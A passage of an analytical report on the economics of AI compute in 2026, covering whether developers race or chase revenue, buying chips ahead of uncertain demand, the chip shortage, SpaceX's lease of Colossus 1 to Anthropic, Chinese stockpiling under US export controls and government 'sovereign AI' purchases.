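The model also assumes that the loser gets nothing. If the loser gets something too, developers compete only for the difference between the two prizes. With $400 billion for the winner and $200 billion for the loser, each spends $50 billion rather than $100 billion. The AI market seems closer to this version. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls a winner-take-all market unlikely because big investors will buy shares in all the main companies, but that isn't much evidence about customers. Sacra offers more useful evidence that many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new models come out.

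In the model, falling chip prices don't change how much developers spend, because only relative spending matters. If the price of chips halves for everyone, each developer still spends V/4 and gets twice as much compute. But the model assumes that all spending happens at once, whereas a real developer can wait for better chips. One that starts two years late can match the leader's old cluster for much less money. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the prize shrinks for whoever arrives second.

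### Are developers racing, or just improving their products?

A simpler explanation for research spending is that better models earn more money. Even a developer with no rivals would buy research compute as long as an extra dollar spent on it raised future profits by more than a dollar.

Anthropic's accounts fit this explanation well. In the first half of 2025, the company earned about 50 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, though this fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue exceeded its compute bill by $14.4 billion, over three times what it reportedly spent on research compute in all of 2025. Staff and other costs slightly exceeded that surplus, but the compute bill also includes research on models Anthropic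 has yet to sell. The 2025 research looks like a good investment even if there is no grand prize.

However, some of that revenue must have come at the expense of other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to its models comparing badly with OpenAI's. If customers care which model is best, a developer has to improve its model just to keep them, which makes ordinary competition look much like a race.

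Anthropic may do research mainly to race other developers or mainly to earn revenue, and its motive would be clearer if every other developer stopped doing research. If Anthropic then made deep cuts to its own research because its existing models were good enough to keep its customers, it was mainly racing. If it continued because a better model could do work that no current model can, it was mainly after revenue. Nobody has tested this, and I have little basis for guessing the result.

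A race makes most sense if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so the warning about rivals is weak evidence on its own. The plan is better evidence, as is the rapid growth in coding-agent use among OpenAI's researchers, though heavier use does not prove that research is going faster.

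A developer may also want to be ahead for reasons other than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If its leaders think the world will be safer with Anthropic ahead, they will value being ahead for more than the profits.

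OpenAI's spending is harder to justify by its revenue so far. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. But a company that expects to grow several-fold might accept such losses even without a race, and OpenAI's revenue grew quickly until this autumn. Revenue seems enough to explain most of the research spending at Anthropic, and it may be enough at OpenAI too. The race probably adds urgency, which would make companies willing to pay more for compute now rather than wait for cheaper chips.

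### Can the same chips do both jobs?

Most AI chips can both train models and run them, so a developer can move chips from research to serving customers when demand is high and back again at night. The software has to support this switch. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns work to four kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD) across several cloud companies. A whole site can also switch uses, as Colossus 1 could when Anthropic rented it.

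The network is the main obstacle to switching. In a large training run, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, all the groups must average their proposed changes to the weights before any can continue. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each change takes up two bytes, and 72 chips share each copy. Each chip then has about 28 gigabytes of changes to average, and the usual method sends about twice that. This takes just over one second on a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second, and 11 seconds on one that is ten times slower. If the calculations in each step take ten seconds, the chips on the slow network spend more than half their time waiting, unless the software can send some of the changes while the calculations are running.

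Inference needs much less communication between racks than training does, because for many models a single rack can hold a complete copy and answer requests by itself. A company that builds a cluster only for inference can therefore save money on the network, but it can't use the cluster efficiently for a large final training run. The cluster can still be used for small experiments, synthetic data and the part of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts tasks, which is itself inference. Since final runs are a minority of research spending, much research could probably move to such a cluster. A training cluster can also serve customers, but its owner has paid for a more capable network than inference needs.

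Memory speed matters for both training and inference, but more for inference, because decoding reads so much from memory. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory is better suited to pre-training, though it loses some efficiency there too. Denain and Wu assumed lower efficiency than usual for the H800 because it matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower links to other chips.

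Developers can train models wherever power is cheap, while inference benefits from being close to users. That benefit is small for written answers, because a signal crosses a continent and returns in about a tenth of a second, while an answer can take ten seconds to write. The delay matters more in voice conversations. Training and inference sites probably differ more in how reliable they need to be. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, but customers notice an outage at once, so an inference site needs better backup power and more than one internet connection.

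During training, thousands of chips calculate and pause in unison, so a site's electricity use can jump or drop within a second. Operators smooth out these swings with batteries, or by making the chips do unneeded calculations during pauses. Electricity use changes more gradually during inference, because thousands of unrelated requests average out and demand follows the time of day. An operator that wants to train models at a site designed for inference may therefore have to add batteries first.

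Switching compute between uses doesn't change how much a developer has. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In any given quarter, it can therefore do little to change its total except buy short-term compute.

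## Buying before the need is certain

Because Anthropic orders most of its compute at least a year ahead, it has to guess how many customers it will have by the time the chips arrive. If it guesses too low, it turns customers away, and if it guesses too high, it pays for chips it doesn't need. Many buyers knowingly risk having too much because they think having too little would cost them more.

### Why buyers commit years ahead

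Installing chips takes much less time than building factories or securing electricity. According to Epoch AI, the GPU cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to put new hardware into service in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the time to build a chip factory at two to four years and sometimes more. Building new memory factories and waiting for a grid connection in the United States also take years, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

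Buyers therefore reserve capacity that doesn't exist yet. CNAS reports that customers have booked TSMC's newest production process through 2028, along with all the output of an Arizona factory that TSMC had not begun to build. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged to receive about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs between 2027 and 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

Demand can change much faster than that. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. On its usual schedule, it would have ordered the compute for that quarter between mid-2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's growth figures imply a run rate of only about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so an order big enough to meet 2026 demand would have looked reckless.

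A developer that runs short of compute has to limit its customers' use, raise prices, cut research or offer a worse product. Carmakers ran short of chips after cancelling orders early in the COVID-19 pandemic. When demand for cars recovered, chip makers had already given the production slots to other customers. CNAS cites an estimate that this cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021, as otherwise finished cars waited for chips worth a few dollars each.

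Buyers can limit the risk by committing early only to the parts that take longest to obtain. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic secures data centre space early but delays committing to chips until its needs are "more certain", according to its share filing (quoted in *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In August 2026 it also set up a venture with two investment firms to build data centres for it (Macquarie, 2026). Delaying chip commitments works well when chips are easy to get, but in 2026 they were harder to get than buildings.

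Buyers can also sign contracts that let them withdraw. About $214 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is conditional or can be cancelled. But some of the conditions protect Anthropic very little, because they depend on whether a supplier can raise money or get permits. If the supplier can't, Anthropic saves the money but doesn't get the compute.

### A worked example

Suppose some capacity costs 100 today. There is a 40% chance that demand will be high, in which case the capacity is worth 220 to the buyer. Otherwise, the buyer has no use for it and resells it for 70.

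The buyer could instead wait and pay 100 only if demand turns out to be high. But the capacity would then arrive late, having lost half its value, and would be worth only 110.

| Choice | Gain if demand is high (40%) | Gain if demand is low (60%) | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy now, with a resale market | 120 | −30 | 30 |
| Buy now, with no resale market | 120 | −100 | −12 |
| Wait, and buy only if demand is high | 10 | 0 | 4 |

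Buying now is the best choice if the buyer can resell and the worst if it can't. The resale price doesn't have to be high, because buying now beats waiting at any resale price above about 27.

The cost of delay matters just as much. If waiting cost nothing, the buyer would have a 40% chance of gaining 120 and no chance of a loss, for an expected gain of 48, compared with 30 from buying now. The central argument of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is that a firm that can postpone an irreversible purchase holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it buys. The expected profit from buying now therefore has to exceed the value of waiting, not just zero. In this example, that happens only if delay would reduce the capacity's value by more than about a fifth.

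The same numbers can be used to work out how much to buy. An extra unit gains 120 if the buyer turns out to need it and loses 30 if not, while waiting gains 10 if the unit is needed and nothing if not. The buyer should keep adding units until the chance of needing the next one falls to about 21%, or to 48% if there is no resale market. With a resale market, the last few chips in a sensible order will be surplus almost four times out of five, so surplus capacity is weak evidence that the buyer made a mistake.

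Whether to leave surplus chips idle is a separate decision from whether to buy early, and leasing them out is usually better. A short lease brings in rent and lets the owner take the chips back if demand recovers. Leaving them idle makes sense when the gaps in use are too short to rent out, when the owner needs a reserve for sudden peaks (as a government might in a crisis), or when the owner's work is too secret to allow tenants in the same building. It can also be reasonable if the only likely tenant is a competitor.

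The weakest part of the example is the fixed resale price. If a buyer's own product fails, other companies will probably want its chips. But if demand for AI falls everywhere, all the owners will try to sell at once, and the price could easily drop below 27.

### The 2026 chip shortage

In 2024 and 2025, electricity was the most common obstacle to building AI compute. By early 2026 it was the supply of chips, according to CNAS, and the main cause was low investment several years earlier. TSMC, which makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and the largest memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had begun.

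Chipmakers had reasons to be careful. Memory makers were losing money at the time, and earlier booms and busts had reduced their industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that building too much would be a disaster for the company.

AI companies could once get more chips by outbidding smartphone makers for existing factory space, but by late 2025 there was little left to take. Utilisation of the production process for the newest Nvidia and Google chips had risen from about 70% early that year to roughly 100%, and TSMC was delaying maintenance to produce more. It reportedly refused requests for extra capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million,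 though they attributed the cut to a shortage of packaging, the step that joins processors to memory.

Memory was scarce too. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks several memory chips to move data faster. Making a gigabyte of it takes three to four times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so producing more of it leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, but the head of the memory maker SK Hynix said the shortage could last until 2030.

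Shortages also lead buyers to order more than they need. Suppose ten cloud companies each need 10,000 chips, but the manufacturer can make only 80,000 and divides them in proportion to orders. If every company orders what it needs, each gets 8,000. If one orders 12,500 instead, it gets about 9,760 and the others get less. If all ten order 12,500, each gets 8,000 again, but the manufacturer now has orders for 125,000 chips when its customers need 100,000. If it builds enough factories to fill those orders, a fifth of its output will have no buyer.

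Something similar happened after the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough. Chip makers expanded to meet those orders and ended up with excess capacity and large losses. Wei said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what TSMC could produce, but that figure is hard to interpret because some of the demand may also have been padding. Rising rental prices are better evidence of a real shortage, because renters pay for every hour they book.

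Even when buyers don't inflate their orders, a shortage encourages them to buy early, because deliveries take longer and surplus chips are easier to resell. Those early orders make the queue longer still. When new factories open, delivery times will shorten and surplus chips will become harder to resell at about the same time, so buyers who ordered early as a precaution will have less reason to keep their orders.

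### Buying to keep capacity from rivals

A buyer might also order early so that its competitors can't. Economists call this pre-emption. In a 1977 paper, Michael Spence argued that an established firm may discourage newcomers by building more capacity than it needs. If a newcomer entered the market, the firm could use its spare capacity to increase output and push prices down. Potential newcomers therefore expect to lose money and stay away.

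Dixit pointed out in 1980 that spare capacity deters a newcomer only if the established firm would really use it once the newcomer entered. If flooding the market would hurt the firm more than sharing it, the newcomer can ignore the threat. AI data centres meet this condition fairly well, since most of their cost is up front.

Pre-emption can also mean outbidding a rival for a scarce site. Suppose a leading developer would earn 100 with the market to itself, but if a rival got the site and competed, each would earn 40. The leader would pay up to 60 to keep the site from the rival, which would pay at most 40. The leader might therefore win the site even if it had no use for it.

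Buying a site to keep it from a rival stops working when the rival can go elsewhere, because the leader would have to buy every alternative site too. No single company is close to cornering the supply of compute, although CEPA describes the AI race as "cornering a physical resource". Even the hyperscalers compete with one another to rent out their compute.

A buyer may place a large early order to pre-empt its rivals or to insure against uncertain demand. If its rivals were sure to get the same amount of compute elsewhere, a buyer that wanted insurance would still place the order, since its own demand would be just as uncertain, but one that wanted to pre-empt them would cancel. Outsiders can't test this directly, but they can look for signs of pre-emption, such as a company buying more than its own highest forecast of demand or leaving chips idle rather than renting them to a competitor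 at a good price.

Anthropic's deal with Nscale, another GPU cloud company, may not be a case of pre-emption. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*, a post on an investors' forum, reports that Google and Microsoft had also discussed taking the capacity but dropped out after reviewing their own needs. If that is right, Anthropic did not take the capacity away from either company.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

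SpaceX rented Colossus 1, the site built for its own chatbot, Grok, to a competitor, which is the opposite of pre-emption. It told investors that the lease would let it earn money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX had tried to link the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away but ran into signal delays, ageing network equipment and mismatched generations of chips. These problems matter much less to a tenant using the site to answer customers' requests than to a company training one model across many sites.

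SpaceX published the terms on 20 May 2026 in the filing for its stock market listing, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

Eight days later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He said the short term was SpaceX's idea because it might need the compute back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. On 1 June, SpaceX amended its filing to say that neither side could give notice in the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk's 180 days was probably the minimum length of the lease.

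Bloomberg's headline figure for the contract was nearly $45 billion over three years, but the exit clause meant that Anthropic had firmly promised only about six months' rent, or at most $7.5 billion. When the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it should publish the full contract, the company replied that its business did not depend substantially on Anthropic, because either side could use the clause to leave and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

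By October, the two companies had expanded the deal. Cape Fear Advisors compare SpaceX's terms from June with those in Anthropic's own filing:

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | April 2027 for one agreement, end of May for the other |

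Anthropic is paying a lot to get compute quickly because it was short when demand jumped. The June terms work out at roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour for about 325,000 GPUs. CNAS cites a March market price of about $5 for the B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, and some of the GPUs in Colossus 1 are older. The comparison is rough because the rent also covers storage and networking, but Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

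The lease was SpaceX's version of the resale option in the worked example. Its own use for the chips had fallen short of expectations, while other developers badly needed compute. The original rent came to $3.75 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's AI business had recently lost $2.5 billion in a quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX has since agreed to rent capacity to Google as well, for $920 million a month from October 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That deal depended on SpaceX delivering 110,000 GPUs by the end of September.

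SpaceX can still take its chips back, but ending both agreements with Anthropic would now cost it about $37 billion a year in rent at the full rate. By late November, more than half of SpaceX's income came from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic can leave too, and plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrives. If it leaves during a slump, SpaceX may find the chips much harder to redeploy than it told the regulator.

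### Chinese firms and US export controls

Chinese companies have also had reason to buy early because the US government might soon forbid the sale. In October 2022, it restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version with links between chips slow enough for the rules to allow its export. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024. Employees of the companies told the newspaper that they feared new restrictions.

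The restrictions came on 17 October 2023 and covered the A800. Companies expected to have about a month before the rules took effect, but Nvidia disclosed a week later that the government had applied them to its chips immediately. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders for the following year. The early orders helped only if the chips had already arrived. Tencent's president told investors that November that the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least two more generations.

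Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese firms, including Huawei and Baidu, were also stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory because they expected the US to restrict it. The US imposed restrictions that December.

In the worked example, a 50% chance of a ban, independent of demand, would cut the value of waiting from 4 to 2, because half the time the buyer could no longer get the chips. A ban would also make chips already in China scarcer. If that raised their resale price from 70 to 100, the average resale price would be 85 and the expected gain from buying now would rise from 30 to 39. Stockpiling can therefore make sense even for a company that is no more confident about its own demand than before.

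It is hard to tell how much of the buying was stockpiling, because Chinese demand for AI was growing anyway. The 2023 orders came during the rush to copy ChatGPT. In early 2025, orders jumped for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules, which Reuters' sources attributed to the popularity of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The US restricted the H20 that April, and in that quarter Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. Some of those buyers would surely have ordered the chips without the threat of a ban. The memory purchases are clearer evidence of stockpiling, if Reuters was right that the firms were storing the memory rather than using it.

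Stockpilers also run the risk that the rules will loosen. The US later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, which made stored H20s less attractive. But CNAS reports that regulatory uncertainty had stalled H200 sales by March 2026, and that Nvidia moved its H200 production capacity to newer chips for American customers. A Chinese company that had put off buying, hoping for H200s, would still have been waiting.

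## Government use and national control

Governments buy AI compute to run their own agencies and to depend less on foreign suppliers. Foreign supply looked less dependable after June 2026, when the United States extended its export controls from chips to AI models that people were already using. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreigner, even one working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). Without warning, businesses and government offices in allied countries lost a tool they relied on, usually with no contractual remedy. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July.

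### The reasons governments give

The simplest reason for a government to want control over AI compute is to protect secret data. An intelligence agency can't paste intercepted messages into an ordinary chatbot, because the company that runs it, or anyone who broke into its network, could read them. The agency needs machines cut off from the internet and run by staff with security clearance, but it doesn't need to own them. Amazon, for example, provides such infrastructure for British intelligence agencies (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*).

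Other governments want access to AI that no foreign supplier can cut off, and for that they need a model they can run themselves as well as chips at home. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through other companies' clouds lost them too, because the order applied to the developer. A government with its own data centre would have been no better off without a model to run there. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an option, but they are somewhat weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

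Storing data locally does not guarantee legal control over it. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping the encryption keys themselves. It is safer still to have a local company run the data centre using American technology. The French firm Thales does this through S3NS, a cloud company it controls that uses Google's software. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that Amazon's new European cloud gives weaker protection from foreign legal demands because Amazon still owns it, even though all its staff are based in the EU.

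Governments also hope domestic compute will create jobs and help local firms. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wants the EU to favour European suppliers in public procurement, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A government that wants to support local jobs and firms cares mostly about who builds the data centre and who gets to use it.

Governments also commonly acquire compute to support national languages, because models trained largely on English often do worse in other languages. But a country could rent chips for a few months, train a model and keep the model. It may not need chips at all: Iceland gave OpenAI Icelandic data in return for access to the company's technology.

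Prestige is the hardest motive to document because few governments admit to it. South Korea comes close to doing so with its stated goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers.

Each reason would disappear under different conditions:

| Stated reason | Change that would remove it |
| --- | --- |
| Secret data | Ordinary commercial data centres become secure enough |
| Uninterrupted access | Foreign suppliers become as dependable as domestic ones |
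| Legal control of data | Foreign courts can no longer reach data that their companies hold abroad |
| Local industry and jobs | The same money would do more for the economy elsewhere |
| National languages | Foreign models work just as well in the national language |
| Prestige | Nobody would find out about the purchase |

### The US intelligence agencies' $9 billion request

In May 2026, the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for American spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Part of the money would pay for data centres that can house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which combines GPUs with an ordinary processor and needs liquid cooling and a lot of electricity.

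The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) couldn't use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions need Grace Blackwell chips. US intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's classified cloud, which uses separate data centres from its commercial cloud. The agencies hadn't set aside enough money in earlier years to prepare those data centres for the newest chips. Amazon can't quickly convert a commercial site because classified sites have stricter security rules.

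Anthropic's Mythos can also run on older chips, so the White House let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat. The administration was also moving $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner. But the new data centres would take a long time to build even if Congress approved the full $9 billion at once.

At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for a commercial AI data centre, $9 billion would buy about 0.24 gigawatts. That is an eighth of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Classified sites presumably cost more, so the agencies would get less. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 averages $9 billion about every 15 days.

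Secrecy best explains this request. The agencies could already do some work on unclassified networks, which run in ordinary commercial data centres, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. The agencies can't have worried much that a foreign supplier would cut them off, because Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American.

It is unclear whether Congress has approved the money. Congress normally passes one bill to authorise intelligence spending and another to provide the funds. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its authorisation bill on 21 May, the day before the New York Times published its report. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) leaves the details to a classified annex. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) followed on 20 July with a bill "significantly increasing funding"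 for the use of frontier AI models, but published no amount. The administration had requested $81.9 billion in April for the whole national intelligence programme. If that request included the $9 billion, the money would be 11% of the total.

The bill that would provide the funds has moved slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated 8 December, would extend stopgap funding to 19 March 2027. Stopgap funding generally continues existing programmes but does not start new ones, so the agencies may have to wait for most of the $9 billion unless Congress has made a classified exception.

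A House draft of the annual defence bill from the same day includes the intelligence authorisation, which Congress usually passes this way, according to CyberScoop. Passing the bill would authorise the spending but not fund it.

Amazon will give intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). The credits make computing cheaper, but the agencies can only spend them on chips that Amazon has already installed.

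### A government reserve or a right to borrow

Four days after the report of the $9 billion request, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. He urged the government to secure "strategic compute", meaning a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff ready to run the most advanced models. His main argument was that new models appear every few months but new data centres take much longer, so a government that waits for a model before preparing to run it will always be late. As an example of good preparation, he cited a Los Alamos supercomputer that was already in place when OpenAI's o3 model came out.

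Lehane compared strategic compute to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which the government created to protect against supply disruptions, though he acknowledged "distinctions" between the two. The biggest is that AI chips become outdated, while stored oil remains usable. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past, then in three years $9 billion of today's chips will do only as much as $4.1 billion of new ones. Lehane also wanted the compute to be "refreshable", which means repeatedly buying new chips.

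OpenAI had a commercial interest in this. Its newest models needed Grace Blackwell chips, which the agencies lacked, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on what they had. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon didn't cover the NSA, and Anthropic was close to signing an NSA contract. More Grace Blackwell chips on classified networks would therefore have removed an obstacle for OpenAI in particular. Lehane may still be right about the shortage, since the White House had approved the request before he wrote. OpenAI's interest is a stronger reason to doubt his claim that the government needs compute beyond a "one time funding request", because OpenAI would benefit from every later purchase too.

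Katherine Carroll, a major in the US Space Force, argued against stockpiling chips in an April op-ed for The Hill, which appears on QOSHE as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026). She wrote that if the military suddenly had to retrain its AI systems during a war, a stockpile of classified chips might be too small. It would also sit idle between crises and compete with commercial buyers for scarce supply. She proposed that the military arrange in advance to borrow commercial data centres in an emergency, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines commit aircraft to the military.

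A rough calculation supports her on cost. Suppose an agency uses 10,000 chips every day but would need 50,000 in a crisis. At $2.35 an hour per chip, keeping the extra 40,000 available all year costs about $820 million. If a crisis lasts one month every five years, renting them only during the crisis costs about $210 million, or an average of $41 million a year, even at triple the normal price. The government could pay data centre owners a retainer of nearly $780 million a year and still break even.

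The calculation leaves out the harm a leak could do. Carroll would rely on software to keep secrets separate from other customers' data and to erase them afterwards. She accepts that such software isn't foolproof. Foreign nationals may also work in commercial data centres. Some commercial customers would need their chips most in the same crisis, for example to defend against cyberattacks.

Borrowing also doesn't help an analyst who needs a good model for everyday work. The $9 billion request was largely for such work, so Carroll's argument is much weaker against the request than against a large idle reserve. Lehane blurred this distinction in his letter by using a shortage in daily use to argue for something he compared to an emergency stockpile. A government could reasonably buy enough classified capacity for its normal work and arrange to borrow the rest.

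### Sovereign AI projects around the world

Outside the United States and China, governments usually call their purchases "sovereign AI". *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a CNAS index last updated in August 2026, lists 185 sovereign AI projects. To qualify, a project must be government-backed, be explicitly tied to national strategic interests and receive substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

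The Middle East and East Asia account for over 80% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. At commercial prices, $300 million buys about 8 megawatts of AI data centre, less than 1% of the capacity of a one-gigawatt site.

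These totals mix money governments have spent with money they have only announced. CNAS warns that its sources don't consistently distinguish early plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and actual spending. Some budgets also cover much more than compute. For example, CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud at $3.54 billion and just over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. A commercial site with that many chips would cost roughly $0.3 billion, so most of the budget presumably pays for other things, such as software and services. The index is therefore better evidence of what governments want than of how many chips they have.

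Most projects depend on American technology. Over three fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% when CNAS released the index in April to 37% in its June data. A project with only domestic partners can still depend on foreign chips, so this rise does not necessarily mean growing independence. For example, CNAS's entry for A.X K1, a South Korean language model, lists only Korean partners, but its developers trained it on Nvidia GPUs.

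CNAS concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's dependence from American cloud companies to other American suppliers. For example, US export controls delayed the Nvidia chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

### How chip vendors promoted sovereignty

Nvidia did a lot to popularise the idea that countries need their own AI. In November 2023, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that every country needs to "build their sovereign AI". He repeated the message in Dubai, and Nvidia formally launched its sovereignty programme in February 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues call Huang and his company "a primary driver and beneficiary" of the term "sovereign AI".

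Nvidia now sells "AI factories", which combine chips, networking, software and data centre designs. By June 2026, it had led or supported them in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. It also makes Nvidia less dependent on the hyperscalers, which are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's.

OpenAI offers countries a different form of sovereignty. Its OpenAI for Countries programme, which had 18 projects under way in June 2026, provides local access to ChatGPT and help building data centres, but customers can't inspect or retrain the underlying models. OpenAI has also shelved its large data centre project in Britain. A country that chose OpenAI to secure its supply of AI would therefore depend on a foreign company's investment plans.

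Vendors clearly benefit when governments buy AI infrastructure, but it is harder to show that their campaign caused the purchases. The number of infrastructure projects grew faster after mid-2024, soon after Nvidia's launch, which is consistent with the campaign having worked. But by then ChatGPT had also made AI a political priority, and the United States had shown that it would restrict chip exports. Governments had been arguing about control of their data for over a decade before Huang's speech. The vendors probably influenced what governments bought more than whether they worried about foreign suppliers. A ministry that wants legal control of its data could change who operates its cloud, but Nvidia has an interest in convincing the ministry that it needs an AI factory.

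### How much compute is enough?

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, argues that a country should decide what its compute is for before buying it. He wrote this after the United States agreed to sell large numbers of chips to the UAE in May 2025, and he describes four domestic goals:

| Threshold | What the country could do | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised inference | Run sensitive, vital or very fast AI services at home | A forecast of demand and well-protected data centres |
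| All domestic inference | Serve all its AI users from its own data centres | A large fleet that grows with use, and probably subsidies |
| Narrow training | Train its own specialised models, for example on military data | Possibly a small number of very new chips |
| Frontier training | Compete with the leading AI developers | Huge amounts of compute and top researchers |

Most countries can afford specialised inference. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running models for government and critical infrastructure costs between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At commercial prices, $100 million buys a site with about 1,260 Nvidia GB200 chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of their speed, these chips could generate about 600 billion tokens a day with a large open-weight model and fairly short prompts. Even if the chips were busy only a third of the time, 200,000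 officials could each generate a million tokens a day.

Serving every user domestically is much harder because demand keeps growing. If a country's token use grew tenfold in a year, as Google's has, a fleet that met all demand today would meet only a tenth of it next year without efficiency gains. Leicht adds that domestic computing often costs more than imports, so the government might have to subsidise it or force companies to use it. He doubts that full domestic supply is a worthwhile goal for many countries.

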